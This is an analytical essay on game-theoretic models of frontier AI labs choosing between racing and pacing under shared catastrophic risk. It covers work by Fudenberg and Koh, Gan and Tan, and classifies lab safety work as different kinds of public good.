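Each firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed and shrinks at a rate of β times its rival's speed, with α larger than β. If both race, both firms' profits therefore grow at α − β. If both pace, which means moving at speed g along the threshold, their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but without risk. With a discount rate r, and per unit of current profit,

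pacing together is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)),

racing together is worth 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual risk. Racing and restraint are equally valuable to the firms when λ = (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is lower, the firms do better by racing, even if they trust each other completely.

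A firm whose rival will race whatever happens faces a higher hazard cutoff for slowing. A leader that drops from full speed to speed g gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. If the rival slowed too, the leader would recover (1 − g)β, because a slower rival takes less of its business. If the rival does not slow, the leader recovers nothing, so slowing pays only when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, which is how much the rival's restraint is worth to the leader.

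| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium; lasting joint pacing is not |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing is an equilibrium; universal racing is not |

In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its strategy, given what the other does. The table covers strategies that respond only to the current position, but Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on the whole history of play. They find that when the hazard is low and the firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level on the threshold race forever in every equilibrium.

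If one unit of time is ten years, r = 3 means that firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. Racing then raises a firm's own annual profit growth by 20 percentage points and lowers its rival's by 10, and the cutoffs are hazards of 5 and 10 per cent a year.

At a hazard of 0.9, or 9 per cent a year, each firm gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. Both would be about 16 per cent better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Between the cutoffs, a firm wants to pace if its rival will. In the free-rider problem in the table of five labs, by contrast, a lab gains by leaving even when the rest cooperate.

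Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. Less expectedly, their formulas also imply that when β rises, meaning the firms take more business from each other, the lower cutoff falls and the upper one does not change. Firms that mostly win customers from one another gain little when they all race, so they have little to lose by slowing down together.

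### What keeps the firms pacing

The simplest way to sustain pacing is a threat: both firms pace until either stops, and then both race forever. For hazards that never exceed the upper cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh prove that lasting pacing is possible exactly when each firm values pacing together at least as much as racing together, and that this threat is enough to sustain it. The result holds for a much wider class of profit functions than the one above. The threat is believable in one sense, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

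Mutual restraint would probably fail Barrett's stricter test, because after a single lapse both firms would be better off forgiving it and going back to pacing, at least while the frontier was not far past the threshold. A firm that expected forgiveness might risk the lapse.

The pacing strategy behind the table needs only temporary punishment. A firm that falls behind races until it catches up, and the leader chooses its best response to that racing. Once the firms are level near the threshold, both hold back again. A firm that jumps ahead can therefore keep its lead only by continuing to race. It then faces the same risk as if both had raced from the start, an outcome worth less to it than pacing.

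The strategy leads to pacing only if safety is not too far behind, because the firms lose growth and face danger while they wait for it to catch up. If the hazard is 0.9 at any distance past the threshold, two firms that are level with each other will accept a joint pause of at most about 0.12 units of time, or fifteen months on the ten-year scale. If safety needed longer than that, they would race forever. On these numbers, if two labs put off restraint for a few years, it could stop being worthwhile for them.

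Above the upper cutoff, a firm with a lead slows down even against a rival that always races. Only the frontier creates risk in this model, so the leader can keep both firms safe by dropping to speed g until the follower catches up. That period of safety is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up, even if it expects the race to resume afterwards.

This gives some support to Anthropic's decision to promise a lone pause only while it has a lead, since a lab that is behind could pause without making the frontier any safer. But Anthropic's promise lapses when a rival catches up, whereas in the model joint pacing begins at that point. Anthropic's other promise, to match its competitors if they are all careful, is closer to the strategy Fudenberg and Koh describe.

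### How much trust a leader needs

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the region between the cutoffs with a leader on the threshold at capability 0.20, a follower at 0.10 and an effective hazard of 0.9. If the leader races from the start, its profits are worth 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit. If it slows until the follower catches up, they are worth about 0.370 if the follower then joins it in pacing, and 0.3396 if the follower keeps racing. Slowing therefore raises the value of the leader's profits by about 7 per cent in the first case and lowers it by about 1.5 per cent in the second. A leader choosing between slowing at once and racing for good should slow if it thinks the chance that its rival will join in is better than about one in six.

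That comparison has the same form as one in an older, informal analysis. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, treated responsible development as a choice between cooperating and defecting. A company cooperates if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the probability it gives to the other company's cooperating, a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. Five things then help cooperation:

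- high trust, a larger p;
- shared upside, a larger a;
- low exposure, a smaller loss from cooperating alone;
- low advantage, a smaller c;
- shared downside, a smaller d.

The leader in the example needs little trust, mainly because it risks little. It gives up only a small lead and is safe while it waits.

The two analyses disagree about close races. Askell and colleagues thought cooperation was harder between close frontrunners, because each has more to gain by defecting while the other holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a small lead makes the leader more willing to wait, because it has less to lose when its rival draws level. With the same numbers, the leader prefers racing permanently to waiting once its lead exceeds about 0.29. On the ten-year scale, a rival that raced while the leader paced would need almost six years to close that lead.

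The difference comes from their assumptions about the prize. Askell and colleagues deliberately analysed pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously and the race has no finishing line. If the first lab to build a very powerful system could shut the others out, a close race would be much more like the one that worried Askell and colleagues.

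They also pointed out that companies may disagree about the danger, which Fudenberg and Koh's model rules out. Suppose one lab puts the hazard of racing at 9 per cent a year and its rival puts it at 3 per cent. With cutoffs of 5 and 10 per cent, the rival prefers racing together to pacing together, so the threat of a race cannot hold it back. The more cautious lab, whose estimate is below the upper cutoff, then has reason to race too. This can happen even if neither lab is reckless, because they may read uncertain evidence differently.

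Askell and colleagues acknowledged that they had simplified the problem, since cooperation comes in degrees, a company can neglect safety without meaning to, and others may be unable to tell whether it is keeping an agreement.

### Hidden models

The argument depends on labs being able to tell whether their rivals are holding back. Schelling assumed that people could see and adapt to the choices of others, but he called this "a special case, and often an especially easy one to deal with." Labs can see what their rivals release, but they know much less about what their rivals are training or using internally.

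Fudenberg and Koh therefore extend the model so that an internal model becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for that long before its rival sees anything, building a lead of (1 − g)L. If both firms then race, the lead is permanent because the rival cannot go faster than full speed. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives if L is no longer than the lag at which cheating and pacing are worth the same. The limits on L below use the same values as before and assume that the hazard is the same at any distance past the threshold.

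| Hazard | Longest lag that pacing survives | On the ten-year scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 5 months |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 10 to 11 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6 years |
| 1.0 or more | no limit | no limit |

With a hazard of 0.9, a cheater would have to hide its progress for six years for cheating to be worthwhile, which seems implausible for a large company. With a hazard near the lower cutoff, a gap of a few months between training and release would be enough. For firms with more to gain from racing, a shorter period of concealment would make cheating worthwhile, because a larger α raises both cutoffs. Racing together remains an equilibrium whatever the lag.

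A firm may therefore gain by committing to reveal its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of an outside evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, working inside the company and tracking its research, which would shorten or remove the lag. This would help a lab that wants its rivals to pace, because they could respond to cheating early and would have less reason to fear it.

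### What the two-firm model leaves out

This model has only two firms, and no others can enter. With a third, two labs that coordinated their pace could be overtaken by one outside the agreement, and we would again have to ask how many labs must join.

The model also assumes that safety progress comes from outside the firms. Nobody pays for it and the firms cannot speed it up, so the model does not address Olson's question of who bears the cost. Safety progress also affects pacing. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 would halve both cutoffs, and at a constant hazard of 0.9 racing would stop being an equilibrium. A lab that paid for research its rivals could use might therefore also lead them to hold back, a benefit that Olson's theory of the sole provider leaves out.

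The assumption that only the frontier creates risk probably makes restraint look easier than it is. If each lab's models carry their own risk, as in the example of five labs with a 2 per cent chance each, a leader that slows down gives up its lead but removes only its own share of the risk. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and they note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

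On the illustrative scale, profit alone gives firms reason to pace together only if they believe that racing carries at least a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year. At that rate, disaster is more likely than not within fourteen years. Labs whose managers think the danger is much smaller would race, even if they could see everything their rivals did.

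## The view that the contest for the market defeats small-group cooperation

If the frontier labs compete for the same customers, it may matter little that there are only a few of them. A lab that could watch the others perfectly could still lose by slowing down, because customers are what Olson called an exclusive good, and the ones it lost would go to its rivals. In the earlier example of five unequal labs, losing business worth 12 was enough to stop the leader from acting alone.

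The figure of 12 was invented. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to work out how large the effect might be for three labs.

### What makes a racing lab wait

Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Three identical labs each choose once what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A lab that finishes early has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Delay helps because safety knowledge builds up with time. In the baseline, one more month of delay cuts the danger still ahead by about 8 per cent, although the labs also spend that month exposed to the risks of the models they already have.

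A lab that is level with its two rivals and delays finishing by a month loses 0.25 per cent of its value because later profits are worth less. Its chance of winning the prize also falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent. Since the prize is worth three times everything else the lab owns, the lower chance reduces the lab's value by another 2.5 per cent. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the hazard by at least 2.75 per cent.

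One lab's delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. Measured by what the whole industry would save in a month, the lab's requirement is therefore three times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent. For any number of labs, a racing lab accepts one more month only if

hazard cut ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where

- N is the number of labs;
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent;
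- κ is the sensitivity of the contest, 0.075, which means that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5;
- π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, one half.

Under a common rule, all the labs finish a month later, so no lab's chance of winning changes and the hazard falls by the full amount. The labs therefore accept the delay if it cuts the hazard by at least r, or 0.25 per cent, whereas a racing lab would need a cut 33 times as large.

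Gan does not cite Olson, but the formula separates two problems that Olson distinguished. The term Nr represents ordinary free riding. A lab that gets a third of the benefit of waiting needs that benefit to be three times the cost. The other term comes from market position, which is an exclusive good. With these numbers, it is ten times as large as Nr.

The labs in this model speed up until another month of delay would reduce the hazard by just enough for them to accept it. Racing labs reach that point with 50 per cent of their computing power on research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would put 0.06 per cent into research, stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. That would nearly halt research, and the labs would finish at all only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A rule that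 could delay the labs by at most a year would still leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### How much of the race comes from the contest

Gan separates the two causes by removing them one at a time.

| What the labs respond to | Hazard cut needed per month | Computing power on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest, and only their own losses | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
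| The contest, and everyone's losses | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, and only their own losses | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest for the market closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule if it is done first, but only 39 per cent if the labs already take one another's losses into account. The average is 65 per cent.

The order in which the two causes are counted matters because each magnifies the other. Of the 8.25 per cent that a racing lab requires, 0.25 comes from discounting, 0.5 from ignoring others' losses alone, and 2.5 from the contest alone. The remaining 5 arises only when both causes are present, because a lab that counts only a third of the benefit of waiting gives three times as much relative weight to the business it would lose. So a policy that dealt with either problem would slow the labs a great deal,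 at least in this model.

The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. When Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a racing lab requires a cut of only 1.7 per cent a month. Removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed second, an average of 44 per cent. On that average, ignoring others' losses explains slightly more of the gap than the contest does.

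Gan infers the strength of the contest instead of measuring it. He assumes that the labs put half their computing power into research, calculates how much of that discounting and free riding can explain, and attributes the rest to the contest. A more dangerous race is harder to explain, so the contest has to be stronger. If the danger is 75 per cent, a year's head start has to multiply a lab's odds by 2.5. At 25 per cent, the same formula implies a factor of only about 1.1. Below about 12 per cent, discounting and free riding alone would push the labs past the assumed pace, leaving nothing to attribute to the contest.

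Gan mentions surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan reasonably argues that the figure for a very fast takeoff should be higher than a general one, but nobody knows how much higher. If 5 to 10 per cent is about right even for a fast takeoff, the labs race mainly because the danger looks too small to justify waiting, and the market prize is a secondary cause.

### When one lab slows down

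Gan then holds one lab to the pace of the common rule, 0.06 per cent of its computing power, and lets the other two respond. They slow from 50 to 35 per cent of theirs. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

These rivals slow down, whereas ordinary free riders would be expected to speed up because they already benefit from the first lab's restraint. If the rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61 per cent. Slowing down lowers it by roughly another 4 points.

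They slow because one competitor has dropped out. Each of the remaining two has nearly an even chance of the prize instead of one in three, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe and slightly less to gain from another month's lead. Restraint does not always slow rivals. Gan shows that with a smaller prize, they would speed up in response to a small act of restraint. In the baseline, they would respond only to a large one.

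The lab that slows down still does badly. It arrives about four years after the others, and its chance of the prize falls from 33 per cent to about 1 per cent. Gan does not report each lab's expected value, so the table gives values calculated from his payoff formula and published figures. A value of 1 is what a lab is worth without the prize and with no danger or delay.

| Labs that keep to the common pace | Research share of the others | Value of a lab that keeps to it | Value of a lab that does not | Chance of catastrophe |
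|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none does | 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 35% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 57% |
| 2 | about 3% | 0.9 | 2.7 | about 16% |
| 3 | none races | 1.6 | none races | 6% |

A lab that holds back alone loses, but two labs that hold back together gain, even though the third gets far ahead of them. The third lab also slows sharply. Its rivals are years behind and it already has about an 85 per cent chance of the prize, so it would rather survive to collect it. The smallest coalition that gains by holding back, Schelling's k, is therefore two of the three labs.

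The table also shows why an agreement among all three labs would be hard to keep. A lab that left would go from 1.6 to 2.7, and the other two would still do better by keeping the agreement than by going back to the race. Barrett found the same weakness in treaties. An agreement between two labs is more stable because if one left, the other would do better to start racing too, and both would end up at 0.5 instead of 0.9. That threat only works if the labs can see and respond to each other's moves, which Gan's model rules out by letting them choose a pace only once. It is also unclear which two labs would accept second place.

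Even on Gan's numbers, cooperation remains possible. But the contest puts a lab that holds back alone at a large disadvantage, and it gives every lab a strong reason to stay out while the others cooperate. The common rule in his model solves this by binding all of them.

### How far to trust the calibration

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The labs in the model are identical, although real labs differ in revenue, reach and the other businesses that support them. Some versions of the calibration fail. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, racing at 50 per cent is not an equilibrium, however strong the contest.

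Gan does not count sales to customers towards a lab's value during the race, which could bias the result in either direction. A lab that moves computing power from research to customers earns more from its present models, which would make slowing down cheaper than Gan assumes. But those earnings would not last long if customers move to newer models as quickly as Anthropic's accounts suggest.

The model fixes safety effort at 5 per cent of a lab's computing power, because labs in it gain nothing from serving customers and would otherwise shift all the computing power used for that into safety. Gan tests this assumption by requiring every lab to devote 25 per cent to safety. Racing labs then put the remaining 75 per cent into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4 per cent. This is why Gan expects the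 White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits, to leave the pace of the race unchanged.

More productive safety research also leads labs to race faster. If each month of research yielded a quarter more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at the old pace, but only to 66 per cent once the labs sped up. In the cases Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. The contest therefore weakens the case for one lab's delay much more than the case for safety research that every lab can use.

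The paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Claude, which is made by one of the labs the paper is about, to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. He says he checked all the output. The condition for delay is short enough to verify by hand, as above. The simulated figures are harder to check, so they deserve less weight.

### When firms can see each other stop

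Gan's conclusion depends largely on the assumption that labs cannot react to one another. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined it. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what makes such an agreement hard.

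Each of the two firms in the model advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Developing the technology creates a growing danger of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the danger disappears once both have stopped.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and the hazard eventually outweighs the gains from advancing, the race always ends. The technology reaches a level at which a firm would prefer to stop if its rival's technology stood still. A firm can then stop first without much fear, because it knows that its rival, as the only one still advancing, will also want to stop. The technology never passes this level in equilibrium, however fierce the contest.

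In a fierce contest the firms still stop, but at a higher hazard. In one of the paper's examples, the prize grows by 30 per cent with each unit of technology, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises. If the firms split the prize evenly whatever they do, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, and the chance that a disaster has already happened is about 22 per cent. If the leading firm gets a larger share, with the sensitivity set at 1, they may carry on until the hazard is 0.8, when that chance is about 78 per cent.

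Cooperation is harder when a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, though stopping remains one too. In the paper's main example, the average delay has to exceed 15 units of time, while the disaster arrives after one unit on average, so monitoring would have to be extremely poor for the delay to matter by itself.

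Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that the other will never stop, whatever happens. With an average delay of two units in the same example, the results depend on how likely a firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

- below about 9 per cent, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium;
- between about 9 and 17 per cent, stopping at once and racing for ever are both equilibria;
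- above about 17 per cent, two rational firms are increasingly unlikely to race for ever, and at 50 per cent the chance is at most about 4 per cent.

These low thresholds are encouraging, but they come from an example with a very high hazard. Faster news can also backfire when firms have little trust in each other, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see before it stops too.

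The ceiling depends on firms being unable to resume once they stop, but a lab can restart a training run whenever it likes. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can resume, threats to do so could keep a race going past the ceiling or support an earlier halt. Their result also changes if danger remains after the firms stop, as it would if finished models could still cause a disaster. Then only growth in the danger discourages further development. A severe but constant danger would not stop the race, and raising the danger by the same amount at every level would prolong it, because the firms would have less future profit to protect.

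Firms can respond to each other in both this model and Fudenberg and Koh's later one, in which two firms can keep pace with safety when the risk is high enough. In both models, the contest defeats cooperation only if the danger is too low, news travels too slowly or trust is too weak.

### A race in which the danger cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, and Tan has the United States and China in mind, not companies. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, takes nearly all of a prize V. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss D. With a chance q that the system is safe and no share for the loser,

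deploying first is worth qV − (1 − q)D − I,

coming second is worth −(1 − q)D.

The expected loss appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. A player prefers to deploy first whenever V exceeds I/q, however large the disaster would be. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (I + (1 − q)D)/q. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect a net loss.

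Suppose the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, the prize is 100 and a disaster would cost each player 1,000. Deploying first is worth −130 and coming second −200, so each player tries to be first. If the disaster would cost 2,000, the values fall to −330 and −400, but the difference is still 70. A worse disaster therefore doesn't change the incentive to race, but it widens the range of prizes for which racing is a mistake.

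The comparison leaves out the case in which nobody deploys, which is worth 0 to both players. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the player does not, so waiting protects nobody. He contrasts his result with a RAND study of players who have not yet begun to race, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a player believes its own restraint could affect what the other does.

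The assumption seems too strong for AI labs, because it requires a rival's model to be certain to arrive and exactly as dangerous as the lab's own. In Gan's model, each lab adds its own danger, so a lab that slows makes everyone somewhat safer. The second lab to arrive also keeps its existing business, whereas Tan's second mover is left with almost nothing. Tan's result is best read as the limiting case of a race with one prize and no way to influence the other side.

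Tan's argument applies more directly to the labs when each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. The disaster then no longer cancels out, but favours going first. In the example, suppose the rival's system has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe. Coming second is then worth −300, and the advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 170. If the disaster is valued at −2,000, the advantage rises to 270. The players most worried about catastrophe would then race hardest, as long as each believed its own system was the safer one. Tan attributes this reasoning, which resembles Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who cannot all be right that their own system is the safest.

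Tan proposes two remedies, which follow from the two causes. The first is to make each player deposit a large sum in advance, which it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The sum would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to one player to produce the best outcome for both, which Tan admits is impossible for the worst disasters. The second is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need to receive about 49 per cent of it for the players to wait as long as their joint interest requires. Google's stake in Anthropic is a form of prize-sharing, but it was made as an investment and probably falls far short of that share.

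## Which kind of collective good AI safety is

The three views disagree partly because they concern different goods, such as shared research and a pause. How much of a good a group gets depends on how much each member contributes and how those contributions combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that adding them up is only one way to combine them.

### The sum, the best and the weakest

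Suppose five labs do safety work at levels of 9, 7, 5, 4 and 2. If the contributions add up, as donations to a fund do, the group's level of safety is 27. If only the highest counts, as when several teams look for the same cure, it is 9. If only the lowest counts, as when five landowners each maintain a stretch of the same sea wall, it is 2.

| What counts | At the start | If the lab at 9 adds 3 | If the lab at 2 adds 3 |
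|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| The best contribution | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| The weakest contribution | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Economists call a good "best-shot" if it depends on the largest contribution and "weakest-link" if it depends on the smallest. Many goods fall between weakest-link goods and those that depend on the sum of all contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to an earlier paper by Hirshleifer, covers these by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 in that order, the five labs' safety level is about 6.7. Another 3 from the leading lab raises it by 0.2, while another 3 from the last lab raises it by 2.5.

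The way contributions combine also affects who decides the outcome. In the earlier example of safety work that comes in degrees, contributions add up, so the largest lab buys 2.56 units and the others add nothing. If the same work were a weakest-link good, a lab that did more than the others would waste its money, so each lab would match the rest up to its own limit. That limit is 2.56 units for the largest lab and 0.10 for the smallest, so all five stop at 0.10. In Hirshleifer's two-person diagram, the less willing person also sets the level.

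The best level for the five labs together would be 0.64, since all five must buy each unit, which brings its total cost to 5. If they had equal shares, each lab's own limit would also be 0.64, but each would go that far only if it expected the others to do the same. Inequality therefore helps a group whose contributions add up but hurts one that depends on its weakest member. In the second kind of group, the largest lab would do better to pay the smallest one to improve than to do more itself.

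With best-shot goods, five equal labs may all want a breakthrough but each prefer that another lab pay for it, and two half-finished attempts don't add up to one success. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports experiments in which people contributed in turn. As the theory predicts, free riding was lowest when the weakest contribution determined the outcome and highest when the best one did. Such games are only a rough guide to companies with billions at stake, but they count against assuming that labs will free ride equally on every kind of safety work.

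### Sorting the work that labs do

*State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a paper which argues that the difficulty of collective action on AI depends partly on whether one actor or several determine the result. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give examples of each type, mostly with governments in mind. They suggest that shared assessment standards depend on everyone's combined effort, that basic monitoring is only as good as it is in the worst-covered country, and that a single breakthrough, for example in mathematically verifying a system's behaviour, could benefit everyone.

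Labs do other kinds of work, and the same questions sort them roughly as follows.

| Safety work | Can a lab keep the benefit to itself? | Could one lab supply it for all? | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment and interpretability research | Only until it publishes | Yes, if the others use it | The best for breakthroughs, the sum for gradual progress |
| Shared evaluation methods | It can keep the results, but not a published method | It can supply the method, but not its use | The sum for devising tests, the weakest for applying them |
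| Security against theft of models | Partly, since it protects the lab's own secrets | No | The weakest, among labs with similar models |
| Restraint in training dangerous systems | No | Only a lab with a clear lead, and for a limited time | Disputed: the sum or the weakest |
| Public trust in the industry | Partly, as its own reputation | No | Probably the weakest |

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, and alignment research both produce knowledge that one lab can use without leaving less for another. If a lab keeps a finding secret, the finding is not a collective good, but the resulting lower risk of an accident at that lab still is. Blomquist and colleagues make a similar distinction between safety itself, which nobody can withhold, and the tools for producing it, which an owner sometimes can. They expect restrictions on techniques such as interpretability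 to be temporary, because the field has a tradition of open publication.

What a second team adds determines whether the best contribution or the sum of contributions matters for research. If it only rediscovers what the first team found, one good programme is enough and the other labs can wait for its results. If it finds failures the first team missed, every programme helps. One could check this by counting how often labs find the same faults when they test the same model independently.

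Publishing a method doesn't mean that rivals will use it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that is easy to copy, in which a developer adds synthetic data to a model's training mix so that the model starts out better aligned. The method needs no new algorithm and seems to reduce the model's general abilities only marginally. That is good reason to expect other labs to adopt it, but it doesn't show that any have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is less hopeful about adoption in general. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. If that is right, much of the missing safety is due to developers not using existing methods, and a lab will not supply it by funding more research.

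**Evaluation methods.** Tests for dangerous abilities are easy to share, and a new test usually adds to the existing ones, so many labs can usefully contribute. But safety also depends on every lab running the tests, because a lab that skips them leaves everyone exposed to the risks of its own models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that risk evaluation is much less useful when developers cannot hold back after a bad result.

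The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which gives them a way to share methods. But Gan notes that the accord does not require them to publish the results of their audits, so the other labs may not learn what an auditor finds at one of them.

**Security.** A thief who wants a powerful model will look for the least protected copy, so among labs with comparable models, the least secure one determines how safe they all are. Extra protection at the best-defended lab does little for the others and may even send the thief to a rival. Weapons proliferation, one of the cases to which Sandler (2006) applied Hirshleifer's distinction, is a similar problem. A lab far behind the frontier isn't really a weak link, however poor its security, because its model is of little use to such a thief.

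Unlike most weakest-link goods, security also benefits the lab that provides it, because it protects the lab's trade secrets. Labs can therefore be expected to invest a good deal in it without any agreement. They have less reason to buy the very expensive security needed to stop a state if a rival's similar model is easier to steal. This reasoning supports Anthropic's decision to change a standard for this level of security from a promise to a recommendation for the whole industry, though the change also saves the company money.

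The models already discussed treat restraint as different types of good. In Gan's model, every lab's restraint removes a share of the danger, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's only the frontier matters. Suppose four of five equal labs stop and the fifth races on in front. Their restraint would remove none of the danger under Fudenberg and Koh's rule, but four fifths of it under Gan's, if that rule is extended to five labs and no lab's danger lingers after it stops.

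Accident records could help decide between them. If labs a year behind the leader have serious accidents with models no more capable than those the leader once ran safely, then each lab adds a danger of its own. If serious accidents happen only with models more capable than any before them, then the danger comes from the frontier, and a lab in second place makes nobody safer by slowing down. The answer may well differ between dangers. Careless handling of a model can happen at any lab, while the first loss of control over a new kind of system would probably happen near the frontier.

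**Trust.** *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the entire industry, and that labs have a strong incentive to cut corners because their competitors would bear most of the cost. It compares such a disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and suggests that a legal mandate could raise AI firms' profits by sparing them one. Blomquist and colleagues mention that the accident led to safety improvements across the United States and eventually contributed to international standards, so other plants also had to change after one operator's failure.

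Whether AI firms share a reputation to the same degree depends on whether the public can tell them apart. An accident at one lab would test this. If customers left every lab, trust would be a collective good, and the most careless lab would set its level. If they moved to the lab's rivals, trust would be a private asset, and the rivals would benefit from the accident. Regulators may respond differently from customers, since a new rule usually applies to careful and careless firms alike. An accident at another lab could therefore bring a careful lab both new customers and new restrictions.

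### When safety work also improves the models

Sorting safety work in this way assumes that it can be separated from work that makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues doubt this in many cases and call the difficulty the "safety-capability paradox". They think tools for detecting harmful content, testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms can be separated. Alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems are harder to separate, because they need advanced models or make models better. Evaluation is only partly separable, since some tests require sophisticated AI. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", where a developer describes an advance in capability as safety work.

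*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests more generally that alignment problems may themselves hold capabilities back, because developers cannot make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system for automated research or products. Solving these problems would then remove a constraint on development.

If safety research produces a more reliable model that customers prefer, the lab gets a private return on it. This eases Olson's problem, because the lab doesn't need its rivals' help, but it also gives the lab a reason to keep the method secret. Blomquist and colleagues worry that talk of public goods could lead companies to invest less, because everybody would expect them to give away what they paid to discover. Each lab could end up doing plenty of safety research for its own benefit but little that is useful to all of them.

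Gan's results on speed are more reassuring than the objection suggests. More productive safety research makes labs race faster, but this cancels only part of the gain, and labs also race faster when safety research becomes less productive. If each month of safety research yields a quarter less knowledge, waiting adds too little safety to be worthwhile, so labs put 95 per cent of their computing power into research and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 89 per cent. If safety research yielded nothing, even a common rule would not slow the labs, because delay would only expose them to danger for longer. Holding back safety research to slow the race would therefore backfire, at least in this model.

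Gan also considers what happens if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research raises the danger on the one frontier they all share, so the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. This result doesn't settle the worry that safety papers give away capabilities, because it assumes full and immediate disclosure. Gan notes that real publications come late, that labs keep some research private and that foreign rivals can read what is published. A safety paper that happens to contain a useful training trick may help every reader go faster.

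In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress helps pacing only up to a point. When the danger grows in proportion to how far the frontier is past the safety threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can race. The firms then pull ahead of safety so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

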